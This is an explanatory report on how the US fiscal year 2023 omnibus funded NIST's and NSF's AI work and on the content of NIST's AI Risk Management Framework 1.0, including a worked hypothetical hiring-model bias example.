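# The US fiscal year 2023 omnibus and its funding for NIST's trustworthy AI work and the AI Risk Management Framework

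## Before the act: NIST's AI duties and the 2023 budget request

The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which President Joe Biden signed on 29 December 2022, gave US federal agencies their annual operating money for fiscal year 2023 (1 October 2022 to 30 September 2023). It is an omnibus, a single act that combines the year's separate spending bills. Division B funds the Departments of Commerce and Justice and the science agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research. Four weeks after the signing, NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence.

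The omnibus neither ordered the AI Risk Management Framework nor paid for most of it, although the two came close together. Congress had ordered the framework two years earlier, and NIST had released two full drafts before fiscal year 2023 began. The omnibus funded NIST's wider AI program for a year, with instructions attached. How much that added depends on what NIST already had, what Congress had already told it to do, and what it had asked for.

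### A laboratory without regulatory power

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. It employs about 3,000 people and hosts some 3,500 guest researchers, according to the Congressional Research Service overview *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Sargent, 2022). Most of its work is measurement. Its atomic clock in Boulder, Colorado, underpins official US time. Its internet time service handles about 40 billion automated requests a day, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Submission to Congress*. NIST staff also help industry bodies write technical standards.

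NIST has no power to license, fine or ban an AI system. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's AI program, told a House subcommittee in September 2022 that NIST, "as a non-regulatory agency", depends on partnerships with government and the private sector. Companies follow its guidance if they find it useful. The AI work described in Tabassi (2022), *Trustworthy AI*, grew out of NIST's long history of testing software developed by others. NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and later evaluated face, iris and speaker recognition. By 2022 it was also trying to define and measure "trustworthy AI", its term for systems that are valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, privacy-enhanced and fair. Tabassi called NIST's current efforts "only a small portion of the research that will be required".

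An account called Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) funds NIST's laboratories. In fiscal year 2022, Congress gave STRS $850.0 million of NIST's $1,230.1 million total; the rest went to manufacturing programs and construction. AI has no account of its own. NIST's budget places the AI program in a portfolio named Advanced Communications, Networks, and Scientific Data Systems, which had a base of $76.5 million in the 2023 request. An appropriation for STRS therefore does not set an amount for AI unless the act specifies one.

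### From request to enacted level

An authorization creates a program or duty and may suggest a sum, while an appropriation provides the legal authority to spend. An agency can therefore have a duty for years and receive much less than the sum authorized for it. In 2007, for example, Congress authorized increases that would have doubled funding for NIST's laboratories and construction in seven years, and in 2010 it authorized slower increases that would have doubled it in eleven. Sargent calculates that actual appropriations for those accounts grew by 42.3% between fiscal years 2006 and 2016.

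The yearly cycle starts with the President's request. Subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees then draft their own bills, twelve in all, and the two chambers settle their differences in a final text. The amount in that text is the enacted level. *Overview of FY2023 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2023) records the following changes in the figures for the fiscal year 2023 bill that covers Commerce, Justice and science.

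| Stage | Total for Commerce, Justice and science |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022, regular appropriation | $79.1 billion |
| President's request for 2023 | $88.8 billion |
| House committee's bill | $86.5 billion |
| Bill introduced in the Senate | $87.5 billion |
| Enacted in December 2022, regular appropriation | $84.7 billion |

The enacted total was below the request and both chambers' bills. Figures from those earlier stages are proposals, which matters when reading press summaries of AI funding.

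### What the accompanying instructions are worth

An appropriations act gives an account a sum and a few conditions. Appropriators put most of the detail in the reports that each chamber's committee writes about its own bill, and then in an explanatory statement about the final act. A typical statement is the House Committee on Appropriations' *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Lowey* (2020), which the committee's chairwoman submitted to accompany the omnibus for fiscal year 2021. It goes through the act division by division.

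The law usually does not require an agency to obey an explanatory statement. Stiff (2021) explains in *Regular Appropriations Acts*, a legal analysis for the Congressional Research Service, that the two chambers do not vote on the statement and the President does not sign it, so it does not go through the procedure the Constitution sets for making law. Courts have applied this principle even where the wording was emphatic. In an act for 2013, Congress gave the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) $500,000 to review how it had carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The explanatory statement required a report to the appropriations committees and set out what the review had to consider. Plaintiffs sued, saying the FBI had ignored new evidence, but the court found that the act did no more than fund a review. In another case, the statement told the Department of Labor to give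 "due consideration" to high-performing incumbent contractors. The department then reserved a contract for small businesses, which shut out the incumbent, and the incumbent lost in court.

Congress can, however, write into the act itself that an agency must spend the money according to the explanatory statement's tables or terms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in 2008 that such provisions are binding. Many omnibus acts also include a general clause giving the explanatory statement the same effect as one from a House-Senate conference committee. According to Stiff, that clause probably does not make the statement law, but a court may give the statement more weight when interpreting an unclear provision.

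Agencies mostly comply anyway, because the people who wrote the instructions will also write next year's bill. In their report for 2021, the House appropriators reminded one Commerce agency of the "comity" that had long existed on the point. NIST has complied with such instructions too, though slowly. In the same report, the committee told the Commerce Department to describe its progress on an earlier plan for AI standards, and to report within 180 days on career paths for federal staff who work on them. NIST responded to both instructions in *A Report to Congress*, citing the committee's paragraphs as its reason for writing. The document is dated 1 March 2022, some fourteen months after the 2021 act became law.

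### The duties that needed money

The first congressional push for a risk framework came in the same July 2020 House report. The House Committee on Appropriations proposed at least $10 million more for NIST's AI research than in fiscal year 2020. Under the heading "Framework for Managing AI Risks", it directed NIST to use part of the increase to set up a "multi-stakeholder process" that would identify the steps needed to develop a framework for the "reliability, robustness, and trustworthiness" of AI systems. NIST was to establish the process and a timeline within 180 days of the act, then update the committee twice a year until the framework was final and public. The committee set no date for the framework itself.

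Congress wrote NIST's AI duties into law on 1 January 2021 with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was part of the annual defense authorization. The resulting provision, 15 U.S.C. § 278h-1, requires NIST to advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, and to support a risk-mitigation framework for deploying AI, technical standards for trustworthy systems, and standards for testing training data and applications for bias. It also allows NIST to carry out a longer list of activities, including producing data sets and supporting research institutes.

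The central order has a deadline. Within two years, the director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework, in collaboration with outside organizations including NSF and the Department of Energy. Congress was fairly specific about the contents:

- standards, guidelines and practices for developing trustworthy AI, for assessing whether a system is trustworthy and for mitigating its risks;
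- common definitions for properties such as explainability, safety, privacy, robustness and fairness;
- case studies of the framework in use;
- alignment with international standards where appropriate, and use of existing voluntary standards and industry practice;
- no requirement to use any particular technology product or service.

The two-year period that began on 1 January 2021 ended on 1 January 2023. In her testimony, Tabassi gave January as the target for version 1.0 and called this consistent with Congress's direction. On a strict count, NIST finished a few weeks late, but Congress had told it to "work to develop" the framework within that period, which is a softer requirement than publishing it.

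The same section authorizes, but does not appropriate, $64.0 million for this work for fiscal year 2021, $70.4 million for 2022, $77.44 million for 2023, $85.18 million for 2024 and $93.7 million for 2025.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on 9 August 2022, added to NIST's AI duties. The act is best known for appropriating about $50 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, much of which NIST would administer. Its AI provisions are in a different division and came with no appropriation. The U.S. Code's section *Artificial intelligence* requires NIST's director to continue supporting AI and data science and to carry out the 2020 Act, including by expanding scientific staff and research infrastructure. Congress also amended section 278h-1 to allow the director to establish testbeds, where AI systems can be tried out under controlled conditions to study what makes them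 fail or leaves them open to attack. The act authorized $979.1 million for STRS as a whole in 2023, rising to $1,283.4 million in 2027, but NIST still needed an appropriation to pay for more AI staff.

### The request of March 2022

By then the 2023 request was more than four months old. NIST had asked for $15 million more for its "Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Centric Challenges" line, an increase of almost half, from $30.42 million to $45.42 million. The money would add 16 positions to the existing 22. NIST sought $142.8 million in program increases for STRS overall. Only the increases for climate and energy ($20 million) and cybersecurity ($18 million) were larger than the one for AI, and quantum science tied with it.

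Of the $15 million, $10 million would go to AI standards, performance metrics and tools, including work through a new AI Collaborative Institute. NIST pictured the institute as a consortium of industry, universities and government that would set up testbeds for regular benchmarking of AI systems. It described this plan as consistent with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The other $5 million would expand NIST's own capacity for research on applying AI to communications, manufacturing and robotics, the control of energy use in buildings, and the discovery of new materials.

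Two thirds of the money was for measuring and standardizing AI, but the staffing and spending tables behind the request show that most of the hiring was for using it. Ten of the 16 new posts were for specialists in using machine learning in those application areas. Three were for computer scientists, a little over one was shared by a statistician and an applied mathematician, and the rest were for administrative or technical support. Pay and benefits for all 16 came to about $1.8 million in the first year. Half of the whole increase, $7.5 million, would have gone out as grants. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that NIST meant to have outside partners do much of the standards and testbed work.

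NIST does not mention the AI RMF in its justification for the $15 million. It lists the framework elsewhere in the submission, among recent accomplishments, as a process already under way. Some of the new money for "standards, performance metrics, and tools" could plausibly have supported the framework, but NIST did not assign it a specific amount or make it depend on the increase.

In return, NIST offered a count of partnerships with universities, companies and other agencies for AI research and development, along with the contributions to standards that would come from them.

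| Partnerships | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Without the increase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

This is a weak measure of value for money. NIST did not explain how it arrived at the numbers, and a partnership counts whether it is productive or nearly idle. The table does at least include NIST's forecast that, if Congress refused the request, the program would still grow, but at about a fifth of the pace.

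The administration requested $45.42 million for NIST's AI line, 59% of the $77.44 million that Congress had authorized for the same year in the 2020 Act. The $32 million gap existed before appropriators acted on the request. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, since NIST also planned some AI research under other headings, such as a $14 million increase for the bioeconomy.

NIST prepared its request before Congress had passed a budget for fiscal year 2022, while the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's rate. NIST therefore measured its increases from that rate, which was $788.0 million for STRS. On 15 March 2022, Biden signed the 2022 appropriation, which gave STRS $850.0 million. The $975 million NIST requested for the account was $187 million above the base in its own tables but, as Sargent points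 out, only $125 million above the 2022 appropriation.

The $30.42 million for AI has the same defect. It is a stopgap figure adjusted for inflation, and it excludes whatever share of the extra $62 million for STRS went to AI in 2022. Appropriators tend to state increases relative to the previous year's enacted level, so adding one to NIST's $30.42 million would mix two baselines and would not give a reliable total for AI in 2023.

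## December 2022: what Congress gave NIST and NSF for AI

Congress finished work on the omnibus on 23 December 2022, the day existing government funding was due to run out. The Senate passed it 68 to 29 and the House 225 to 201, with one member voting present, according to the University of Colorado's *Fiscal Year 2023 Federal Omnibus Package*. President Biden signed it six days later.

The AI figures and instructions come from the explanatory statement that Senator Patrick Leahy, then chair of the Senate Committee on Appropriations, submitted on 20 December. It appears in the Congressional Record as *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Leahy* (2022). The NIST part has three short paragraphs on AI, two of them a single sentence long.

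### NIST's total, and what was left for the laboratories

Congress gave NIST $1,627.285 million for fiscal year 2023, about a third more than in 2022. This was more than the $1,467.5 million NIST had requested because it included earmarks, money that Congress assigns to named projects and recipients and that NIST has to pass on to outside recipients.

| Account | Enacted for 2023 | Earmarks | Remainder |
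|---|---|---|---|
| STRS (laboratories) | $953.0 million | $62.5 million | $890.5 million |
| Industrial Technology Services (manufacturing) | $212.0 million | none listed | $212.0 million |
| Construction | $462.3 million | $332.3 million | $130.0 million |
| Total | $1,627.3 million | $394.8 million | $1,232.5 million |

Without the earmarks, NIST received about $235 million less than it had asked for. In *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023), the American Institute of Physics (AIP), whose news service follows federal science budgets, counted 65 earmarked projects, most of them at universities and many only loosely related to NIST's work. The largest was $45 million for a computing facility for water research at the University of Alabama.

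STRS, the account that pays for NIST's AI work, also included earmarks. Its total grew by $103 million, or 12%, from $850.0 million in 2022. Without earmarks, the 2023 appropriation was $890.5 million, only 4.8% more than the whole 2022 appropriation.

### From $15 million to $4 million

NIST had asked for $15 million more for AI. In June 2022, the House Appropriations Committee proposed at least $9 million above the 2022 level, in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2023* (2022), House Report 117-395. The final agreement provided "no less than $4,000,000" above that level. The three other largest increases NIST had requested for STRS programs also shrank, but by smaller proportions.

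| Program | Increase requested | House committee | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and energy measurement | $20 million | at least $20 million | at least $11.5 million |
| Cybersecurity | $18 million | $18 million | at least $7.5 million |
| Artificial intelligence | $15 million | at least $9 million | at least $4 million |
| Quantum science | $15 million | at least $10 million | about $5 million |

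The table somewhat exaggerates the cuts, because NIST measured its request against the lower stopgap rate, while appropriators measured their funding against the 2022 enacted level. The quantum figure in the last column is AIP's comparison of the $54 million minimum for 2023 with the 2022 minimum.

Earmarks probably explain much of the drop between June and December. The House committee and the final agreement both gave STRS $953.0 million, but earmarks within the account rose from $18.1 million to $62.5 million, leaving $44.5 million less for everything else. The four programs in the table lost about $29 million between the two versions. The appropriators gave no reason for the smaller AI increase, so this explanation is inferred from the amounts.

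The House committee's list included one AI project, $2 million for a Center for Equitable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Morgan State University in Maryland. That is half the $4 million minimum increase for NIST's whole AI program. Earmarks like this come out of the $62.5 million and do not count toward the $4 million.

### How large was NIST's AI budget?

The appropriators stated the AI increase but not the base, so published totals for 2023 differ. AIP puts NIST's AI budget for 2022 at about $34 million. Adding the $4 million increase gives a minimum of about $38 million for 2023. AIP does not show how it calculated the 2022 figure, but it is plausible because NIST's own base of $30.42 million reflected the stopgap rate, before Congress raised the 2022 appropriation for STRS by $62 million.

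AIP's base also allows a fairer comparison of the three stages. NIST requested $45.4 million in total, and the House proposal would have brought it to about $43 million. The final floor of $38 million was about $7 million below the request and just under half of the $77.44 million Congress had authorized for 2023. It was 4.3% of STRS excluding earmarks, or 4.0% of the whole account.

*Sweeping Appropriations Act of 2023 Makes Unprecedented Investments in AI*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives a lower total of $35 million, also without explanation. That is close to $34.4 million, the result of adding the $4 million to NIST's stopgap base, which would mix the two baselines. AIP's figure is the better one to use, as an approximation and a minimum. Congress set no upper limit, and NIST could spend more on AI from the rest of STRS if its other obligations allowed.

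The sources also disagree about STRS. AIP reports that the account rose to $930 million, "excluding earmarks and supplemental funds", while the explanatory statement's figures give $890.5 million. AIP also reports $67 million in supplemental money for NIST, with $27 million for manufacturing and $40 million for disaster work such as investigating building failures. The disaster money nearly matches the difference between the two STRS figures, and AIP appears to have included it in its figure by mistake. AIP's total of $1.23 billion for NIST's base budget adds up only if STRS received $890.5 million. A White House schedule for releasing NIST's funds, published by OpenOMB, also lists 2023 disaster-relief money alongside the STRS external projects, which suggests that the disaster money went through the same account.

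### The instructions to NIST

Besides the money, the final agreement contained four instructions on AI, and they differ in force.

Congress directed NIST to develop resources that government, companies and universities could use to train and test AI systems, model AI behavior and compare systems. The wording is broad enough to cover data sets, benchmarks, testbeds and evaluation software. It is closer to the $10 million part of NIST's request, for standards, metrics and tools, than to the $5 million part, for using AI in fields such as manufacturing. The appropriators did not divide the $4 million between hiring and grants. That amount would have covered the first year's pay for all 16 positions NIST had requested, leaving a little over $2 million toward the $7.5 million of grants in the same plan.

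Congress encouraged, but did not require, NIST to keep up with growing demand for its Facial Recognition Vendor Test, which measures the accuracy of developers' face-recognition software, and to improve the test in line with the previous year's instructions. NIST had to do any such work "within the funding provided", so it would draw on the same money.

The instruction on algorithmic bias is one sentence that adopts the House Appropriations Committee's language. The committee had encouraged NIST to explore ways to "understand, measure, and manage" bias in AI systems, and to give organizations technical guidance on testing an algorithm for bias before they start using it. The adopted language still only encourages this work, and it sets no deadline or funding amount.

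The wording on the risk framework is firmer. NIST *shall* continue the "multi-stakeholder process of developing a framework" for risks to the reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems, and *shall* update the appropriations committees "as soon as is practicable". Most of this repeats the House instruction for fiscal year 2021. In June 2022 the House committee had only reminded NIST of that instruction and asked for a progress report.

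Congress set aside no specific sum for this instruction on the framework, so neither the $4 million increase nor the $38 million was the framework's budget. The increase was for AI research and measurement science in general, and NIST could pay for the framework work from its AI money or from elsewhere in STRS.

The appropriators also wrote about developing the framework, but not about helping companies adopt it, training people to use it or checking whether it worked. The instruction did not prevent NIST from spending its general AI money on those tasks, and the 2020 Act already required periodic updates. But the instruction was nearly out of date when Biden signed the act, because NIST published version 1.0 less than a month later, with more than eight months of the fiscal year left. AIP's February 2023 article accurately called the publication "consistent with" Congress's language, but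 the timing rules out a stronger claim because the framework was nearly finished before the statement existed.

Two other provisions touched on AI less directly. An earlier House report had required NIST to review the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the House committee was waiting for that review. Congress also provided up to $8 million more for standards in "critical and emerging technologies", twice the minimum increase for AI. According to AIP, NIST planned to use that money to train federal staff as "standards liaisons" and set up a center of excellence. The House appropriators were concerned about China's growing role in international standards bodies. Some of this work could involve AI, but the appropriators did not reserve a share for it.

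### How far the instructions bound NIST

How binding these paragraphs were depended partly on the clauses around them. Section 4 of the act, the usual general clause, gives the statement the same effect as one from a conference committee. According to Stiff's analysis, this probably does not make the statement law.

Under the statement's introduction to the Commerce, Justice and science division, House Report 117-395 "carries the same weight" as the statement unless the statement or the act specifically provides otherwise. The House encouragement on bias would therefore have applied even without the sentence adopting it, as would the committee's request for the review of the commission's report. But the House's $9 million did not carry over, because the negotiators wrote that they were not adopting the House funding levels for STRS programs.

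In practice, Congress controlled the money by restricting reprogramming, which means shifting funds from one purpose to another within the same account, such as NIST taking money from AI to repair its research reactor. Section 505 of the act sets the procedure. The statement adds that agencies may not cut or reprogram any program named in the statement or the House report without prior approval from both chambers' appropriations committees. If the two committees gave different answers and the agency could not reconcile them, the request failed. Agencies could not submit reprogramming notices after 1 July 2023, except in extraordinary circumstances.

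Section 528 required each agency to send the committees a spending plan, signed by its head, within 45 days of the act becoming law. The deadline for NIST's parent department was 12 February 2023. Because an increase was defined only as an amount above the previous year's level, the plan was the committees' first chance to see what figure an agency was using for that level and whether it had met the minimum.

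These controls protected the amount of AI money much better than they protected any particular use of it. If NIST had spent $2 million less on AI than the floor, the committees could have found the shortfall in its accounts and questioned it in the next budget round. It would have been much harder to show that NIST had done too little to "model AI behavior". The framework update had no deadline, whereas NIST had 120 days to report on the country's biomanufacturing capacity.

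### NSF: a much larger sum, with a ceiling

Congress gave the National Science Foundation $9,539,011,000, according to the NSF pages of the statement in the Congressional Record (2022). House Appropriations Committee Democrats described this as an increase of $701 million over 2022 and listed a further $335 million to carry out the science division of the CHIPS and Science Act. Of the $9.5 billion, $700.2 million came from Division N, the part of the omnibus for disaster relief and other supplemental spending, so NSF's regular appropriation was almost flat.

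Congress provided NSF "up to $686,000,000" for AI-related grants and interdisciplinary research initiatives. This is about 18 times the estimated minimum for NIST, but it was a maximum, so NSF could spend less and still comply with the statement. NIST, by contrast, had to increase its AI spending by at least $4 million. The wording looks deliberate, since on the same page the appropriators gave climate and sustainability research "not less than" $970 million and quantum information science a flat $235 million. They did not include a 2022 figure for AI at NSF, so the $686 million does not indicate how much of the money was new.

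Summaries of the act tend to omit that the NSF figure is a ceiling. Perkins Coie lists "$686 million" for NSF without the "up to", and says the act allocates over $1 billion to AI research and development across the government. The specific AI amounts in the firm's list add up to $876.5 million, more than three quarters of it NSF's ceiling. The total passes $1 billion only if it includes a $252 million allocation to Customs and Border Protection, and the firm itself describes only part of that allocation as being for AI tools.

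The instructions to NSF are nearly all encouragement. The appropriators adopted the House committee's language on AI and repeated its encouragement to invest in the "ethical and safe development of AI" and to keep expanding the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university-led research centers. They noted that academic researchers often cannot find or afford enough computing power, and encouraged NSF to help them buy time on high-end commercial cloud systems for machine learning. NSF was also to continue its workforce programs, including AI courses for students outside computer science, and to reach out particularly to community colleges and minority-serving institutions.

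The NSF paragraph on algorithmic bias lists NIST as one of the agencies with which NSF might fund research. The appropriators were interested in how biased systems affect decisions about employment, housing and credit, and in how to correct the bias. The corresponding language for NIST is less specific and does not name any area of use. The NSF paragraph also suggests a sensible division of labor, in which NSF pays outside researchers to study the problem and NIST turns the results into guidance on testing. But Congress only encouraged the partnership and gave neither agency a separate amount for it.

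The $686 million was a limit on all of NSF's AI-related grants and research initiatives, including work to make AI systems safer, make them more capable or apply them in other sciences. The appropriators encouraged "ethical and safe development" among several other things, but they did not define "safe", reserve a share of the money for it or ask NSF to report what it spent. The text of the agreement therefore doesn't show how much of the money was for safety, and NSF could have followed every instruction in it while spending very little on safety.

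## January 2023: what the AI Risk Management Framework says

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF on 26 January 2023. That was 28 days after President Biden signed the omnibus and 25 days after the two-year deadline Congress had set in the 2020 Act.

### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST began the work in July 2021 with a request for information, a public notice in which it asked what the framework should cover. Most of the dates below come from NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021).

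| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information, with responses due by 15 September after an extension |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| December 2021 | Concept paper, with comments due by 25 January 2022 |
| 17 March 2022 | First draft, with comments due by 29 April |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop, including a day on harmful bias |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, with comments due by 29 September |
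| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts, from more than 240 organizations. In their comments, researchers at UC Berkeley (2021) concentrated on risks to democracy, security, human rights and well-being, and on global catastrophes. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wanted more about what happens after deployment and closer alignment with international standards. Version 1.0 covers monitoring after deployment, but it mentions catastrophic risks in only one sentence.

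The dates also show that appropriations from before fiscal year 2023 paid for most of the drafting. Fourteen of the eighteen months fell in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and by the end of them NIST had released both drafts and held two of the three workshops. Even if the 2023 appropriation is counted as funding everything from 1 October 2022, when the government was still running on stopgap funding, it covered less than four months' work: the last workshop, the final revisions and the release.

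The late budget probably does not explain the missed deadline either. In August 2021 NIST thought it could release version 1.0 by the end of 2022, according to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021). By December 2021, a year before Congress finished the omnibus, NIST (2021) was already aiming for "early 2023".

### Risk, harm and tolerance

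NIST's 42-page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST gives no formula for combining them, so each organization must decide for itself how a rare, severe failure ranks against a frequent, minor one. However, NIST gives top priority to any risk of serious injury or death.

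NIST's definition of harm covers individuals, groups, organizations, society and the environment. Wilson Sonsini's *NIST Releases Its Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives damage to a person's civil liberties, safety or economic opportunity as examples. This is broader than a company's ordinary risk management, which is mostly about harm to the company. Under NIST's definition, a job applicant rejected by a faulty model counts as harmed even if the company never hears about it.

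NIST says AI risks are hard to measure, partly because experts do not agree on robust ways to measure risk or trustworthiness. A company that buys a system may use different metrics from the company that built it, and the builder may not disclose its own. Laboratory results may not match results in real use. When a system replaces human work, a fair comparison needs a baseline for how well people did the job, which is hard to produce because people and machines do it differently.

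Risk tolerance is an organization's readiness to bear risk to reach its goals. NIST writes that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". If a law, regulator or professional body has already set a limit, the organization should follow it. Otherwise the organization should define its own reasonable limit.

The framework comes closest to setting an absolute limit in its passage on unacceptable risk. Under that passage, an organization should safely stop building and using a system that is about to cause significant harm, is already causing severe harm, or poses a catastrophic risk, until the danger is under adequate control. The organization itself still judges whether a system meets any of these conditions.

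### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The 2020 Act called for common definitions, and NIST supplied them in a list of seven characteristics, borrowing several from existing international standards.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | There is objective evidence that the system does its intended job, and it keeps working without failure for a given time under given conditions |
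| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | The system resists unauthorized access and attack, and recovers or degrades safely when something unexpected happens |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which is a precondition for holding anyone responsible |
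| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means in context |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organization deals with harmful bias and discrimination, and with wider concerns about equality and equity |

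NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. Accountability and transparency affect all the others, because outsiders have trouble checking whether an opaque system is secure, private or fair.

Improving one characteristic can worsen another. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can become a fairness problem. If a hospital adds random noise to its records so that nobody can identify a patient, the noise will most damage predictions about small groups, for whom the hospital has few records. NIST advises analyzing such trade-offs and resolving them openly, with reasons. It acknowledges that analysis cannot determine how much accuracy to give up for privacy, because that depends on the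 values at stake.

NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this means a company cannot make up for a system's unfairness by making it very secure. But NIST adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting and that some matter more than others, so the company first has to decide which ones matter for its system.

The framework distinguishes three kinds of bias, none of which requires prejudice on anyone's part. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, as when a firm's old hiring records reflect decades of exclusion. Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias affects how people use the output, for example when a recruiter reads too much into a score. NIST also says a system with little harmful bias may still be unfair if people with disabilities cannot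 use it.

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The practical part of the AI RMF is called the Core. NIST divides it into four functions, then into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and builds a culture of attention to risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
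| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides how to respond to the risks, responds, and keeps watching | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes a result, and the organization chooses how to achieve it. One under Map reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Under Measure, the organization should test the system against those tolerances, showing that it is safe and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is what remains after the organization has acted. Under Manage, the organization should have people and procedures ready to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance departs from its intended use.

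Measure is the longest function mainly because one of its categories has 13 subcategories, which cover evaluation for the trustworthy characteristics and matters such as test documentation and environmental impact. NIST also says regular assessments should involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.

The Govern function applies throughout. Once it is in place, NIST expects most users to move on to Map, which should give them enough information for an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system. After that, they can use the functions in any order and repeat them as the system or its surroundings change. An organization with limited resources can use only some of the subcategories.

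### Profiles and the Playbook

NIST wrote the Core for any sector and any kind of AI, so users have to adapt it, and the result is called a profile. A use-case profile applies the functions to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers something many industries share, such as the use of large language models. An organization can also write a current profile of how it manages AI risk and a target profile of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gaps. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles.

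Congress had asked for case studies of the framework in use. Version 1.0 contains none, understandably, since nobody had used it yet. NIST invited organizations to submit their own profiles.

The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, has more practical advice. For each subcategory, it has background, suggested actions, questions to answer in the organization's records and further reading. When the second draft of the framework came out, the Playbook covered only Map and Govern, according to *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website. NIST released the first complete Playbook on 30 March 2023.

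NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on testing, gives more concrete suggestions than the Core. It suggests that organizations break down test results by characteristics such as race, age, gender and disability, record metrics they considered but did not use, and explain why they left any known risk unmeasured. It also suggests that they "define acceptable limits for system performance", which leaves the choice of limits to them. NIST did this deliberately, and its *Playbook FAQ* describes the suggestions as "specific but not too granular" so that they remain non-prescriptive.

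### An invented example: a hiring model

In a hypothetical case, a large employer buys a model that decides which job applicants get an interview. In a trial, the model selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A (30%) and 90 of 500 from group B (18%). The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 18/30, or 0.60.

**Govern.** Before the trial, the employer should have identified which employment laws apply, named the people responsible for the tool and made senior executives accountable for decisions about its risks. It also needs a policy on outside suppliers, because the vendor built the model and may have tested it differently. NIST asks for clear roles but does not say who should have the power to stop the tool.

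Under **Map**, the employer records what the model is for, who it could harm, and how likely and serious the harm is. Unequal selection between groups is an obvious harm to include. The employer should also write down its risk tolerance, for example that no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate.

That number comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, not from the AI RMF. NIST (2022) cites the guidelines in its separate report on AI bias. Under their "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.80 generally counted as evidence of adverse impact on a group. To reach 0.80, Group B would have needed a selection rate of 24%, or 120 people selected instead of 90.

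Under **Measure** 2.11, the employer should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. It should also report how uncertain they are. With 1,500 applicants, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. With 50 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean 15 selections against 9, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. NIST noted in its bias report that US federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show both statistical and practical significance.

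The Core does not specify which fairness measure to use, so the employer has to choose that too, and the choice can reverse the finding. Suppose 400 of the group A applicants and 120 of the group B applicants are qualified, and the model selects 240 of the qualified applicants from group A and 72 from group B. A qualified applicant then has a 60% chance of selection in either group. By that measure the model treats the groups equally, although the ratio of overall selection rates is still 0.60. This result depends heavily on who decided which applicants were "qualified", and whether that judgment carries the systemic bias NIST warns about.

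Under **Manage**, the employer decides whether to go ahead. Given its 0.80 limit, it should not deploy the model as it stands. It can add human review, drop the tool or have the vendor change the model. NIST also asks it to consider alternatives that do not use AI. If it deploys a revised version, it should document the remaining risk, monitor the results and give applicants a way to appeal.

If a second employer with the same model and results had set its limit at 0.50, the model would have passed. Unless a law or sector rule required a stricter limit, both employers could truthfully say they had followed the AI RMF.

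### Criticisms and NIST's reasons

The most common complaint about the AI RMF is that it is voluntary. The organizations most inclined to cut corners are also the least likely to adopt it. Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would make it mandatory for federal agencies.

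This is mostly a criticism of Congress, which had ordered a voluntary framework. NIST acknowledges that effective risk management needs accountability, suitable incentives and commitment from senior leaders, and that using the AI RMF "alone will not lead to these changes".

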